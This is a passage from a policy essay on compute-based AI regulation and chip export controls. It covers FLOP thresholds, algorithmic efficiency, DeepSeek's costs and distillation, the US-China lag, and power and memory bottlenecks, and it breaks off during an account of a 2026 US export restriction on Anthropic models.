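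This can determine whether a model exceeds the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 7 trillion tokens, which takes 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer then has the model generate 5 trillion tokens of attempted solutions to mathematics problems, keeps the 10% that are correct, and trains the model on those. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six.

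| Stage | FLOP if only the kept text counted | FLOP under the European guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | 8.4 × 10^24 | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| Writing the solutions | 0.2 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| Training on the correct ones | 0.6 × 10^24 | 0.6 × 10^24 |
| Total | 9.2 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

Under the guidelines, the discarded attempts push the model over 10^25.

The guidelines leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and synthetic data that anyone can download. If a developer distills a new model from a stronger one, they also leave out the compute used to train the stronger model. A company could use 10^26 FLOP to train one model and 10^24 to distill it into another, and the second would fall below the threshold. The New York draft's clause on distilled models would have closed this gap. California's and New York's laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training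 on the results of the model's own attempts) but don't mention synthetic data, so it is less clear whether they count text that a developer generates for the original training run.

Under the guidelines, a company that fine-tunes another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if its own training uses more than a third of the original model's compute. If it doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, and the original model poses systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 paper on enforcing AI rules through chips, puts fine-tuning at typically under 1 percent of the original compute, so nearly everyone who adapts a model will avoid those duties. The European Commission concedes that few modifications meet the test today and describes it as mainly forward-looking. California's definition also seems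 to exclude nearly everyone who adapts a model, because a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or plan to use, more than 10^26 operations.

### Why a regulator might start with compute

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the fullest argument for these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They recommend compute as an initial filter, an easy way to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Compute roughly tracks capability, a developer can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can check it against chips and electricity bills. They think none of the alternatives, such as parameter or data counts, risk estimates, and capability tests, works as well at the start of the process.

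Heim and Koessler think the safeguards a developer needs should depend on the model's capabilities rather than on compute, so they would add capability thresholds at a later stage. The European guidelines also call compute an "imperfect proxy", but use it because it combines model size and training data in one figure. SB 53 is consistent with this reasoning and may have been influenced by it. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to change the definitions. The department must consider how early developers can tell whether the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

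### Hooker's case against thresholds

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued against compute thresholds in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She concluded that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

She argues, in part, that the same number of FLOP can produce quite different models. DeepMind's Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with about the same training compute, for example, so no FLOP threshold could separate them. Developers can also improve a model with little extra training by letting it compute for longer when it answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below the threshold as powerful as those above it. Regulators would struggle to enforce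 a threshold that counted this compute, because the amount would depend on each customer's use.

Those who favor a filter can reply that it only has to be right on average, because a closer look follows. This works when the filter catches a harmless model, since the developer can contest the presumption in Europe and mostly has to write reports in California. But a dangerous model that the filter misses never gets the closer look. The European Commission can partly correct such mistakes by designating a model below 10^25, but it has to learn about the model first. California has no such power. Its legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that it may need to pass another law.

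How well a compute threshold works depends on which danger the law is meant to prevent. If only the most capable models of the day could cause a catastrophe, compute is a decent filter, because frontier developers use very large amounts of it even when they also have the best methods. If the danger begins at a fixed level of skill, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, Hooker's case against compute thresholds is stronger, because algorithmic progress keeps lowering the compute needed to reach that level. The 2023 order's lower threshold for biological data was an attempt to deal with one such case.

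Algorithmic progress also weakens export controls, but it calls for a different response there. When a rival can do more with its existing chips, a government that wants to preserve its lead has to restrict more chips. A safety regulator, which has no rival to hold back, instead has to decide whether its compute threshold is still in the right place.

### How many models cross the line

A regulator may not know whether to raise or lower a compute threshold. If the danger starts at a fixed level of capability, better training methods are a reason to lower it, because models can reach that level with less compute. But compute is also getting cheaper and developers are buying more of it. A fixed threshold therefore covers a growing number of models that are nowhere near the frontier, which is a reason to raise it.

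*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with more models added each year than the year before. The AI Diffusion Rule also used 10^26, for its control on model weights. The forecast dates from April 2025 and depends on how fast spending on AI grows, so the exact numbers are uncertain, though the upward trend is much less so. The paper warns that such growth could strain the agencies that enforce the rules and burden a growing number of developers.

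This will affect Europe first because its threshold is lower. Its law also defines the top class by comparison with the most advanced models, and 165 models can't all be among the most advanced, so providers will have stronger grounds over time to contest the presumption. The Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but it is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 27, 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

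### Revenue, capability and duties on companies

The $500 million revenue test in California and New York is easy to check and spares universities and small companies the heavier duties. But it measures a company's ability to pay for compliance rather than how dangerous its models are. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing yet would owe only the lighter duties, even if it had the most capable model.

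The cost test in SB 1047 had a different weakness. Cheaper chips would have exempted more and more models above 10^26 FLOP, whether or not they were less dangerous. At 40 percent of peak speed, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million hours of H100 time. At $2 an hour, the run costs $140 million, but below about $1.40 an hour it costs less than $100 million, and the law would no longer have covered it.

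Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators care about. The European law already makes capability the legal standard, presumes from a model's training compute that it meets that standard, and lets the Commission specify benchmarks. SB 53 requires large developers to set their own capability thresholds for catastrophic risk and to assess their models against them. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and its developer may already be using it internally by the time the results come in. The tests are also immature. The European Commission expected outside evaluators to use inconsistent methods at first, and said it might have to work out a common approach. Under both laws, compute mainly determines who has to do the testing.

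Another option is to put the duty on the company instead of the model. The September Senate draft that Stan describes would impose a duty of care on AI companies. In American law this generally means that a company must take reasonable precautions against harm it could foresee, and a court can decide afterwards whether it did. Such a duty could cover a small but dangerous model that a FLOP threshold would miss, but companies would be less certain in advance about what they had to do. The draft also includes a power to block unsafe models, but officials can't examine every model before its release, so even with a duty of care they would need some quick way to choose which ones to examine.

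## Whether capability still follows compute

Chip controls and compute thresholds are both based on the assumption that developers who use more compute get more capable models. Governments hope that companies with the most chips will be first to build each new generation of models, and that rivals with few chips won't be able to build comparable models afterwards. The first could happen without the second, if the laboratory with the most chips were first every time but everyone else caught up within months.

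Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress", both for training models and for running them, though it also describes algorithms and data as important. But developers have kept finding ways to get more out of the same chips, and a laboratory can acquire some of a stronger model's ability without paying to train one.

### Better training methods

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of five to 14 months. At the central rate, a result that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 1.25 × 10^24 two years later, so a later model could match one above the European threshold while staying well below it.

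Some of this progress comes from better text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, because losses measured on different texts can't be compared. In their largest runs, of 10^19 FLOP, newer data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold and newer model designs cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Most of this gain belongs under data in Buchanan's triad, though analysts usually call all of it algorithmic progress.

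Small experiments probably understate the gain from better designs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many methods do little or even hurt in small training runs but help in large ones. In its invented example, mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token, makes a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. Patel and Han's largest runs used about one thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute, so they would have missed nearly all of a gain like that.

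In a country short of chips, a laboratory that can run only small experiments may discard a method that would have worked at full size. If a competitor with more chips publishes the method, the laboratory gains less from it than the competitor does, because its own runs are smaller.

### OpenAI's loss curve

The newest evidence on training comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist. It reports how well OpenAI's base models, which have finished only the long first stage of training on text, predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. Pachocki measured this with perplexity, another way of expressing loss, and proposed it as a basis for shared safety standards.

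*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for the AI evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an internal model. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of between four and ten times. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a base model gave to the correct next token grew by about 2 percent a year before February 2026 and by about 17 percent a year afterward.

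A loss curve can't show whether better methods or more compute caused the change. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous commentator on the forum LessWrong, thinks that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up the first stage of training, then fixed the problem, applied two years of research at once and used the chips it had accumulated in the meantime. If so, part of the acceleration is a delayed effect of added compute. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't insist that it is right.

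The size of the break is also uncertain. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact, and that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubts that this explains the curve. Anthropic's loss curve, published on December 4, also seems to fall faster in 2026, though less clearly and on different text.

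### Computing at answer time

Mowshowitz points out that in the earlier, flatter part of OpenAI's curve, the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before answering. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released about a year later. The two had roughly the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is therefore equal to more than a year and a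 half of progress at the faster rate.

Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling-laws paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, draws a similar lesson in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He writes that large-scale reinforcement learning made Anthropic's models much more capable while hardly changing their loss, the quantity that the 2020 scaling laws predicted. Loss now misses a good part of what makes a model useful.

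These gains still took compute, since in reinforcement learning a model has to produce huge numbers of attempts. Epoch AI found that progress sped up when developers began using more compute to run models, more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, though it can't fully separate the effects of the three. One of its four measures showed no acceleration, but that measure comes from a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers may not have trained for it.

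To see how spending moves from training models to running them, suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, each token takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP.

- A short answer of 500 tokens takes 10^14 FLOP.
- A reasoned answer of 50,000 tokens takes 10^16 FLOP, 100 times as much.
- A training run of 10^25 FLOP uses as much compute as a billion reasoned answers.

If ten million people each ask three such questions a day, answering them uses as much compute in 33 days as the training run did. A company with many customers can therefore run short of chips even if training its model took little compute.

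Running models also depends on different features of a chip. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long, multi-step tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The agent measure includes memory and the links between chips. TPP leaves both out, so TPP understated what Nvidia's H20 could do.

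### The falling price of a given score

The best answers now take more compute, but the price of an answer of a given quality keeps falling. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell about 13-fold a year across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 percent on a test of doctoral-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

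The price of reaching a given score fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games. It fell much faster just after a model first reached the score (75-fold a year) than two years later (4.7-fold). Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new capability until competitors arrive.

Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the fall in AI prices. Roodman and Bye say that AI prices fell six times as fast as the price of computing. Measured on a logarithmic scale, that means computing prices fell about 1.5-fold a year, leaving about 8.5-fold a year for smaller models, better methods, lower profit margins and anything else. One reader objected that AI companies lose money, so investors may be paying for some of the fall.

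Other estimates are lower, partly because they measure something else. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used about 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that, after adjusting for quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 2.1-fold. It also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models used more tokens, which offset the lower price per token.

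| What the estimate tracks | Fall per year | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute for a given loss, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | Ho and colleagues |
| Training compute for a given test score, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold | Patel and Han |
| Cheapest way to reach a given score | 13-fold | Roodman and Bye |
| Price of a given level of performance | 5- to 10-fold | *The Price of Progress* |
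| Posted prices, adjusted for quality | 2.1-fold | Zhu |
| Price of a completed task | None | Zhu |

The 13-fold figure people usually quote describes what a customer pays for last year's ability, so it is a poor guide to how fast a country could train a frontier model with fewer chips. The first two rows are more relevant to a government that restricts chips for training.

### What DeepSeek said it spent

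In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, the base for its reasoning model R1. According to the unusually precise technical report, DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about 2.79 million chip-hours. The company put the cost at about $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

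- 2.79 million chip-hours ÷ 2,048 chips ≈ 1,360 hours, or 57 days
- 2.79 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $5.6 million
- 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek trained V3 with about ten times the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3 and a third of the European threshold. Meta used 30.8 million H100 hours, about 11 times as many GPU hours as DeepSeek, to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which came out five months before V3. V3 did better than the Llama model on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported.

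DeepSeek stated that the $5.6 million covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments with designs, methods and data. The figure is based on a rental price for chips, so it also leaves out the cost of owning a cluster, and it excludes salaries. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and the hedge fund behind it had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, most of them weaker versions made for China, and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. The hedge fund may also have used the chips. DeepSeek later put the extra cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, again for the training run alone.

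Many readers compared the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for one training run with American companies' total budgets, which made DeepSeek look hundreds of times more efficient. Dario Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost Anthropic a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He thought DeepSeek had matched American models that were seven to ten months older, for roughly what one would expect given how fast training costs were already falling. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but Amodei was right to compare one training run with another.

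### Two readings of R1

On January 27, 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Investors apparently feared that developers would need fewer chips, but developers have needed more. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

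Critics of export controls thought R1 showed that the controls had failed. A Chinese company had come close to the best American models, and the restrictions may even have pushed its engineers to use computing power more efficiently. V3's design offers some support for this, since DeepSeek's engineers assigned 20 of each H800 chip's 132 processing units to managing communication to cope with the chip's slower links. Nvidia, which wanted to keep selling to China, said that DeepSeek had used computing power that complied fully with the controls.

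Supporters of the controls pointed to the same chips, the H800s, which DeepSeek could buy legally until October 2023. They saw R1 as evidence of a loophole that BIS had since closed. They also quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

The supporters are right about the timing, which makes R1 a weak test of the stricter 2023 rule. But if chips with slower links were enough to train a model that close to the frontier, the 2022 rule set its limit in the wrong place, and a government choosing the next limit can't be sure it will do better.

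Chinese developers continue to complain about a shortage of chips. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model had narrower knowledge of the world than Google's best model because it used less compute in the first stage of training. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American laboratories within three to five years at 20 percent or less. Executives have a motive to blame chips when their models fall behind, but DeepSeek's explanation is more convincing than most because the company tied the shortage to a particular weakness and said it planned to fix that weakness with more compute.

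### Distillation

American laboratories have a different explanation for some of China's progress. In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek. In a February 2026 memo to the House committee on competition with China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models and said that people linked to DeepSeek had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

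Later that month, Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000, or about 1 percent of the total, to DeepSeek, the company that Americans discussed most.

In its responses to reviewers of the R1 paper, which Nature published in September 2025, DeepSeek denied deliberately training R1 on OpenAI's outputs. It said, however, that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This is hard for any developer training on web data to avoid, because the web is now full of such text.

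If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens (an assumption, since Anthropic gave no figure), they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 percent of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. That is too little text to replace the first stage of training. In the later stages, where a model learns to reason through a problem or use software tools, a few hundred thousand good examples can make a large difference, and producing them from scratch takes many failed attempts. Distillation therefore saves compute mainly in these later stages, which mattered most between 2023 and 2025.

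Distillation helps a developer follow, because it needs a stronger model to copy. Anthropic argued that it also strengthened the case for chip controls, because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. That argument, which supports a policy Anthropic already favored, is only partly convincing. Training on 32 billion tokens takes far less compute than training DeepSeek's V3, although a developer would usually need a strong base model first.

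### Who gains from efficiency

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of getting more from each chip: an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect, which lets every developer, including the richest, reach a higher level.

More efficient methods can spread an existing capability to more developers without changing who reaches the next one first. Suppose a model needs 100 units of effective compute to do one task and 400 units to do a harder one. Three developers have 100, 30 and 5 units, so only the largest can do the easier task. If methods then become four times as efficient, the developers have 400, 120 and 20 units. The middle developer can now do the easier task and the largest can do the harder one, while the smallest still can't do either.

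Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the largest investors in compute will probably discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and could prepare defenses before others develop the same ones. That lead can be short. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier.

In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Tabarrok (2026) thinks the open models are less of a threat than they seem, because frontier companies' own models also become cheaper to run at any given level of performance. This is a good reply to a company worried about losing customers, but it does little to reassure a government worried that someone will use last year's capabilities to make a weapon.

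All of this depends on everyone having the new methods. If the leader keeps a method secret, only the leader's effective compute rises. If a follower invents a method and publishes it, as DeepSeek did with several of its techniques, the leader can apply it to more chips than the follower has.

### The American lead in months

In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that American companies had built every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023. Chinese models had reached the same scores an average of seven months later, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. R1 came out four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models.

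Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests, provides an independent comparison for later in the year. Kimi K3 fell from third to ninth on its list. The gap shrinks when a Chinese laboratory releases a model and widens when American laboratories release theirs in response, so a comparison on any one date can mislead. In November, Kai-Fu Lee estimated the gap at six to 12 months, which is an investor's judgment but falls in the same range.

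A country that stays seven months behind the frontier is further behind in ability when the frontier moves faster. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a seven-month lag is a gap of about 8 points. At the 6 points a year of models without long reasoning, it would be only 3.5.

Percentage gaps, such as China Daily's 3 percent, are harder to interpret. Zhu removed benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training. The ranking of models hardly changed, but the distances between them changed enough to alter the price index by 0.49 log points a year. The order of two models is therefore more reliable than the size of the gap between them. Public scores also leave out models that laboratories use only internally. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss figures include an internal model well ahead of its released ones.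 If American laboratories hold back more than Chinese ones do, China's true lag is longer.

Compute can roughly account for a lag of this size. Suppose two developers use the same methods, one has seven times the compute, and the compute needed for a given result falls 2.8-fold a year. If neither buys more chips, the smaller developer needs nearly two years to match what the larger can do today:

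log 7 ÷ log 2.8 ≈ 1.9 years

If both also triple their compute every year, the smaller one's effective compute grows 8.4-fold a year, and the lag falls to about 11 months. Chinese companies together have around a seventh of the compute that the leading chip designers have sold, though no single laboratory can use all of it. The observed lag averages seven months, and distillation, good engineering and rented chips could all help explain the difference. This calculation is rough and uses convenient numbers, but it shows why a large advantage in chips can produce only a modest lead in time.

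The record since 2023 therefore supports the hope of leading in AI much better than the hope of keeping others from catching up. American companies, with far more chips, have led throughout. Better methods, cheaper models and distillation have let Chinese companies follow, usually within a year. The evidence that chips caused the American lead is weaker, since American companies also had more money, an earlier start and many of the most experienced researchers. We also can't observe how far behind China would be without the controls, or whether it would have caught up.

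### Running many copies

A developer that matches last year's best model still needs chips to run it. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarizes an Epoch AI estimate that up to almost two billion AI agents could soon exist if they all ran on cheap models. If agents were divided in proportion to compute, Chinese companies, with a seventh of it, would have fewer than 300 million. The actual number depends on how long each agent reasons. An agent that reasons ten times as long needs about ten times the compute, so the same chips support about a tenth as many.

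A shortage of compute may be hardest to escape when running models at scale. A laboratory can copy a published method or distill a rival's answers, but it still needs the chips to run a million agents. Cheaper models help, though customers may respond by asking for longer and harder tasks, as they did when reasoning models made each token cheaper and each answer longer. A country's best model could then be only months behind the leader's, while the leader's models do several times as much work in total.

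## Other inputs now named as the bottleneck

Running AI models at scale takes electricity, buildings and memory as well as processors, and an economy gains from the models only if people use them. In 2025 and 2026, analysts and officials variously named electric power, chip manufacturing, access to the strongest models, and adoption as what now limits progress or decides who leads. Some also named data held by companies, which China's data exchanges have had trouble getting them to release.

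The belief in compute combines three claims. Chips give a country computing power, computing power gives it better models, and better models make it richer and stronger. People who think electricity or memory is the main shortage accept all three and disagree only about what limits computing power. People who think adoption matters most reject the third claim, and if they are right, chip controls restrict the wrong thing.

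*The Compute Coalition* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, makes the strongest recent case that compute is still decisive. It argues that the countries hosting AI data centers will shape who controls AI and what values it contains. The United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in May 2025. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana.

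A country can host computing power without controlling the models trained on it. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models in rented data centers abroad, and there is no sign that the host governments gained any say over them. Hosting matters more to the United States, which also has legal authority over the chips and most of the leading developers.

### Electric power and sites

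A company can build a data center faster than a utility can build the power lines to supply it. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, puts gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory and chip packaging on one chart of bottlenecks in *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). The chart's scale runs to six years.

Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects that they will use roughly 1,000 a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, as Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports. Their average draw would rise from about 55 gigawatts to about 114. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) attributes three-quarters of the growth, or nearly 390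 terawatt-hours, to AI facilities.

The agency also tracks 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). Running all of them at full power for a year would use 438 terawatt-hours, more than the agency expects AI facilities' annual electricity use to grow by 2030. Both figures can be right only if some sites open late, run below capacity or were already operating in 2025. Asianet Newsable reports that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support, and that developers won't build all of them.

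Part of this shortage is administrative. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including wind farms, solar farms and data centers, are waiting in connection queues worldwide. Flexible connection rules and equipment that gets more out of existing lines could connect up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects in the near term.

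American developers are trying to avoid the queue by building gas plants on site, but this may not be faster. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025, and according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, an on-site plant needs 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the data center it serves. Only about a fifth of the projects the agency tracks by satellite had started clearing land or building.

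The Carnegie paper shows why companies are in a hurry. In its financial model of an illustrative 100-megawatt American data center, opening a year late costs more than $500 million over the center's life, or over 5 percent of its total value. The paper compares other costs with the cost of that delay, and the dollar figures for taxes and tariffs below apply its ratios to $500 million.

| Change | Cost over the data center's life |
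|---|---|
| Opening one year late | More than $500 million |
| Paying double for electricity | Less than a one-year delay |
| Losing typical state tax incentives | About $300 million |
| Moderate tariffs on AI servers | About $170 million |

If these estimates are right, getting electricity quickly is worth much more to a country than getting it cheaply. The United States and the United Arab Emirates lead the paper's ranking of countries because large projects move fastest there, and Germany comes last. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Because one assumption can move a country three places, the ranking deserves little weight, though it supports the point about speed. The model also measures investors' returns, which tell us little about who will build the best AI. The paper recommends a coalition of democracies, which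 would have to decide how to deal with the undemocratic Emirates.

China is well placed to supply electricity. By official figures, it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, mostly solar and wind, while the United States added about 50. Solar panels and wind turbines produce well below their capacity on average, so the gap in electricity produced is smaller. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency expects coal to supply nearly half the power for China's AI data centers, and gas about 60 percent of the power for America's large data centers by 2030.

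Plentiful power can partly make up for inferior chips. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that provinces such as Gansu and Guizhou were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centers that used Chinese chips, which needed 30 to 50 percent more electricity than Nvidia's H20 to produce the same output. The subsidies make these chips cheaper to run, but they don't relieve the memory shortage that limits how many chips Huawei can make.

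China may also have a chokepoint in power equipment. Data centers need power electronics and batteries, and the International Energy Agency warns that some of this equipment depends on inputs from a few producers, notably China. Trade restrictions have already affected the minerals and batteries involved.

Both governments have acted on the claim that power is a limit. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to speed up environmental reviews for data centers that need more than 100 megawatts and to offer federal land for them. The order did not shorten the wait for a grid connection, which depends mostly on utilities and regional grid operators. Since 2022, China has had a program to put data centers in its western regions, where energy is plentiful. Both policies are meant to help countries use more chips, so they refine the belief that compute gives a country an advantage.

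### Memory, packaging and the newest factories

An AI processor is assembled from parts made by several companies. One factory makes the logic chip that does the arithmetic, another makes the high-bandwidth memory, and a packaging plant mounts them side by side on a common base. A manufacturer with plenty of logic chips but no memory can't complete any processors, so the rule that the scarcest input sets output holds almost exactly.

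According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, packaging and data-center power have each limited AI at times since ChatGPT's release, but the limit is now silicon again. The largest cloud companies would spend even more if TSMC and the memory makers could produce enough. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying that when he asked cloud companies about power, they told him they had started planning their electricity supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck. Wei was speaking to investors, so he had reason to emphasize strong demand, but he was also admitting that TSMC was holding up its customers.

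One cause is that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are all moving their AI chips to TSMC's 3-nanometer process, N3, in the same year. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that AI chips could take 86 percent of N3 capacity by 2027. At that point, even if TSMC refused every phone maker, it could increase its N3 output of AI chips by only about 16 percent (14 ÷ 86). Further growth would require new capacity.

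Memory is just as scarce, and the IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last through at least the end of 2027. An opinion piece in Manufacturing Dive reports that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which control production, have allocated everything they can make in 2026, at gross margins of 60 to 70 percent. The piece accuses them of deliberately creating the shortage, but high margins are weak evidence of that because any shortage produces them.

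Morales, summarizing the International Energy Agency's November report, concludes that the real bottleneck is the power grid rather than chips. Chips could still be a bottleneck too, because grid limits vary by place and by company. Manufacturers sell chips worldwide, so a chip shortage affects everyone, while a grid can be full in Virginia and have room elsewhere. The largest cloud companies also secured electricity years ago, which a newer company could not have done.

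Suppose a company has grid connections for 3 gigawatts but can get only enough chips to use 2, so chips are its bottleneck. If it can get 5 gigawatts' worth of chips the next year but no new grid connections, power becomes the bottleneck. The bottleneck can therefore change in less time than it takes to build a factory or a transmission line, and a government that funds only the input that is scarce today may finish building just as another input runs short.

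Taiwan and South Korea do most of the manufacturing, and American companies place most of the orders. China is in the worst position, since American controls deny it the best memory and Huawei's output depends on getting more memory. The shortage also means that selling chips to China leaves fewer for American customers, because memory that goes into an H200 for ByteDance can't go into a chip for them. BIS's condition that these sales not delay American orders makes sense only if chips are scarce.

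The CHIPS Act was supposed to bring more of this manufacturing to the United States. TSMC has moved up the opening of its second Arizona factory from 2028 to 2027, but Intel has delayed production at its Ohio site, so the law has done little so far to ease the current shortage. The shortages strengthen the case for using compute as a lever, since a few companies in allied countries control the scarcest parts, but they also leave American developers dependent on those companies.

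### Access to the strongest models

A person with an account can use a leading model without owning chips or employing researchers. As models get better at finding software flaws, writing code and doing research, a government could try to keep a rival from using them. A developer can close an account at any time, but it can't recall weights that someone has downloaded.

The United States restricted foreign access to two AI models for 18 days in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a license before it exported Fable 5 or a related model, Mythos 5, or released either to any foreign person anywhere. This covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The department used an "is-informed" letter, which lets it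 tell one company privately that it needs a license, without issuing a public rule. Anthropic then cut off every customer, Americans included, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). To keep serving Americans, it would have had to check each user's nationality.

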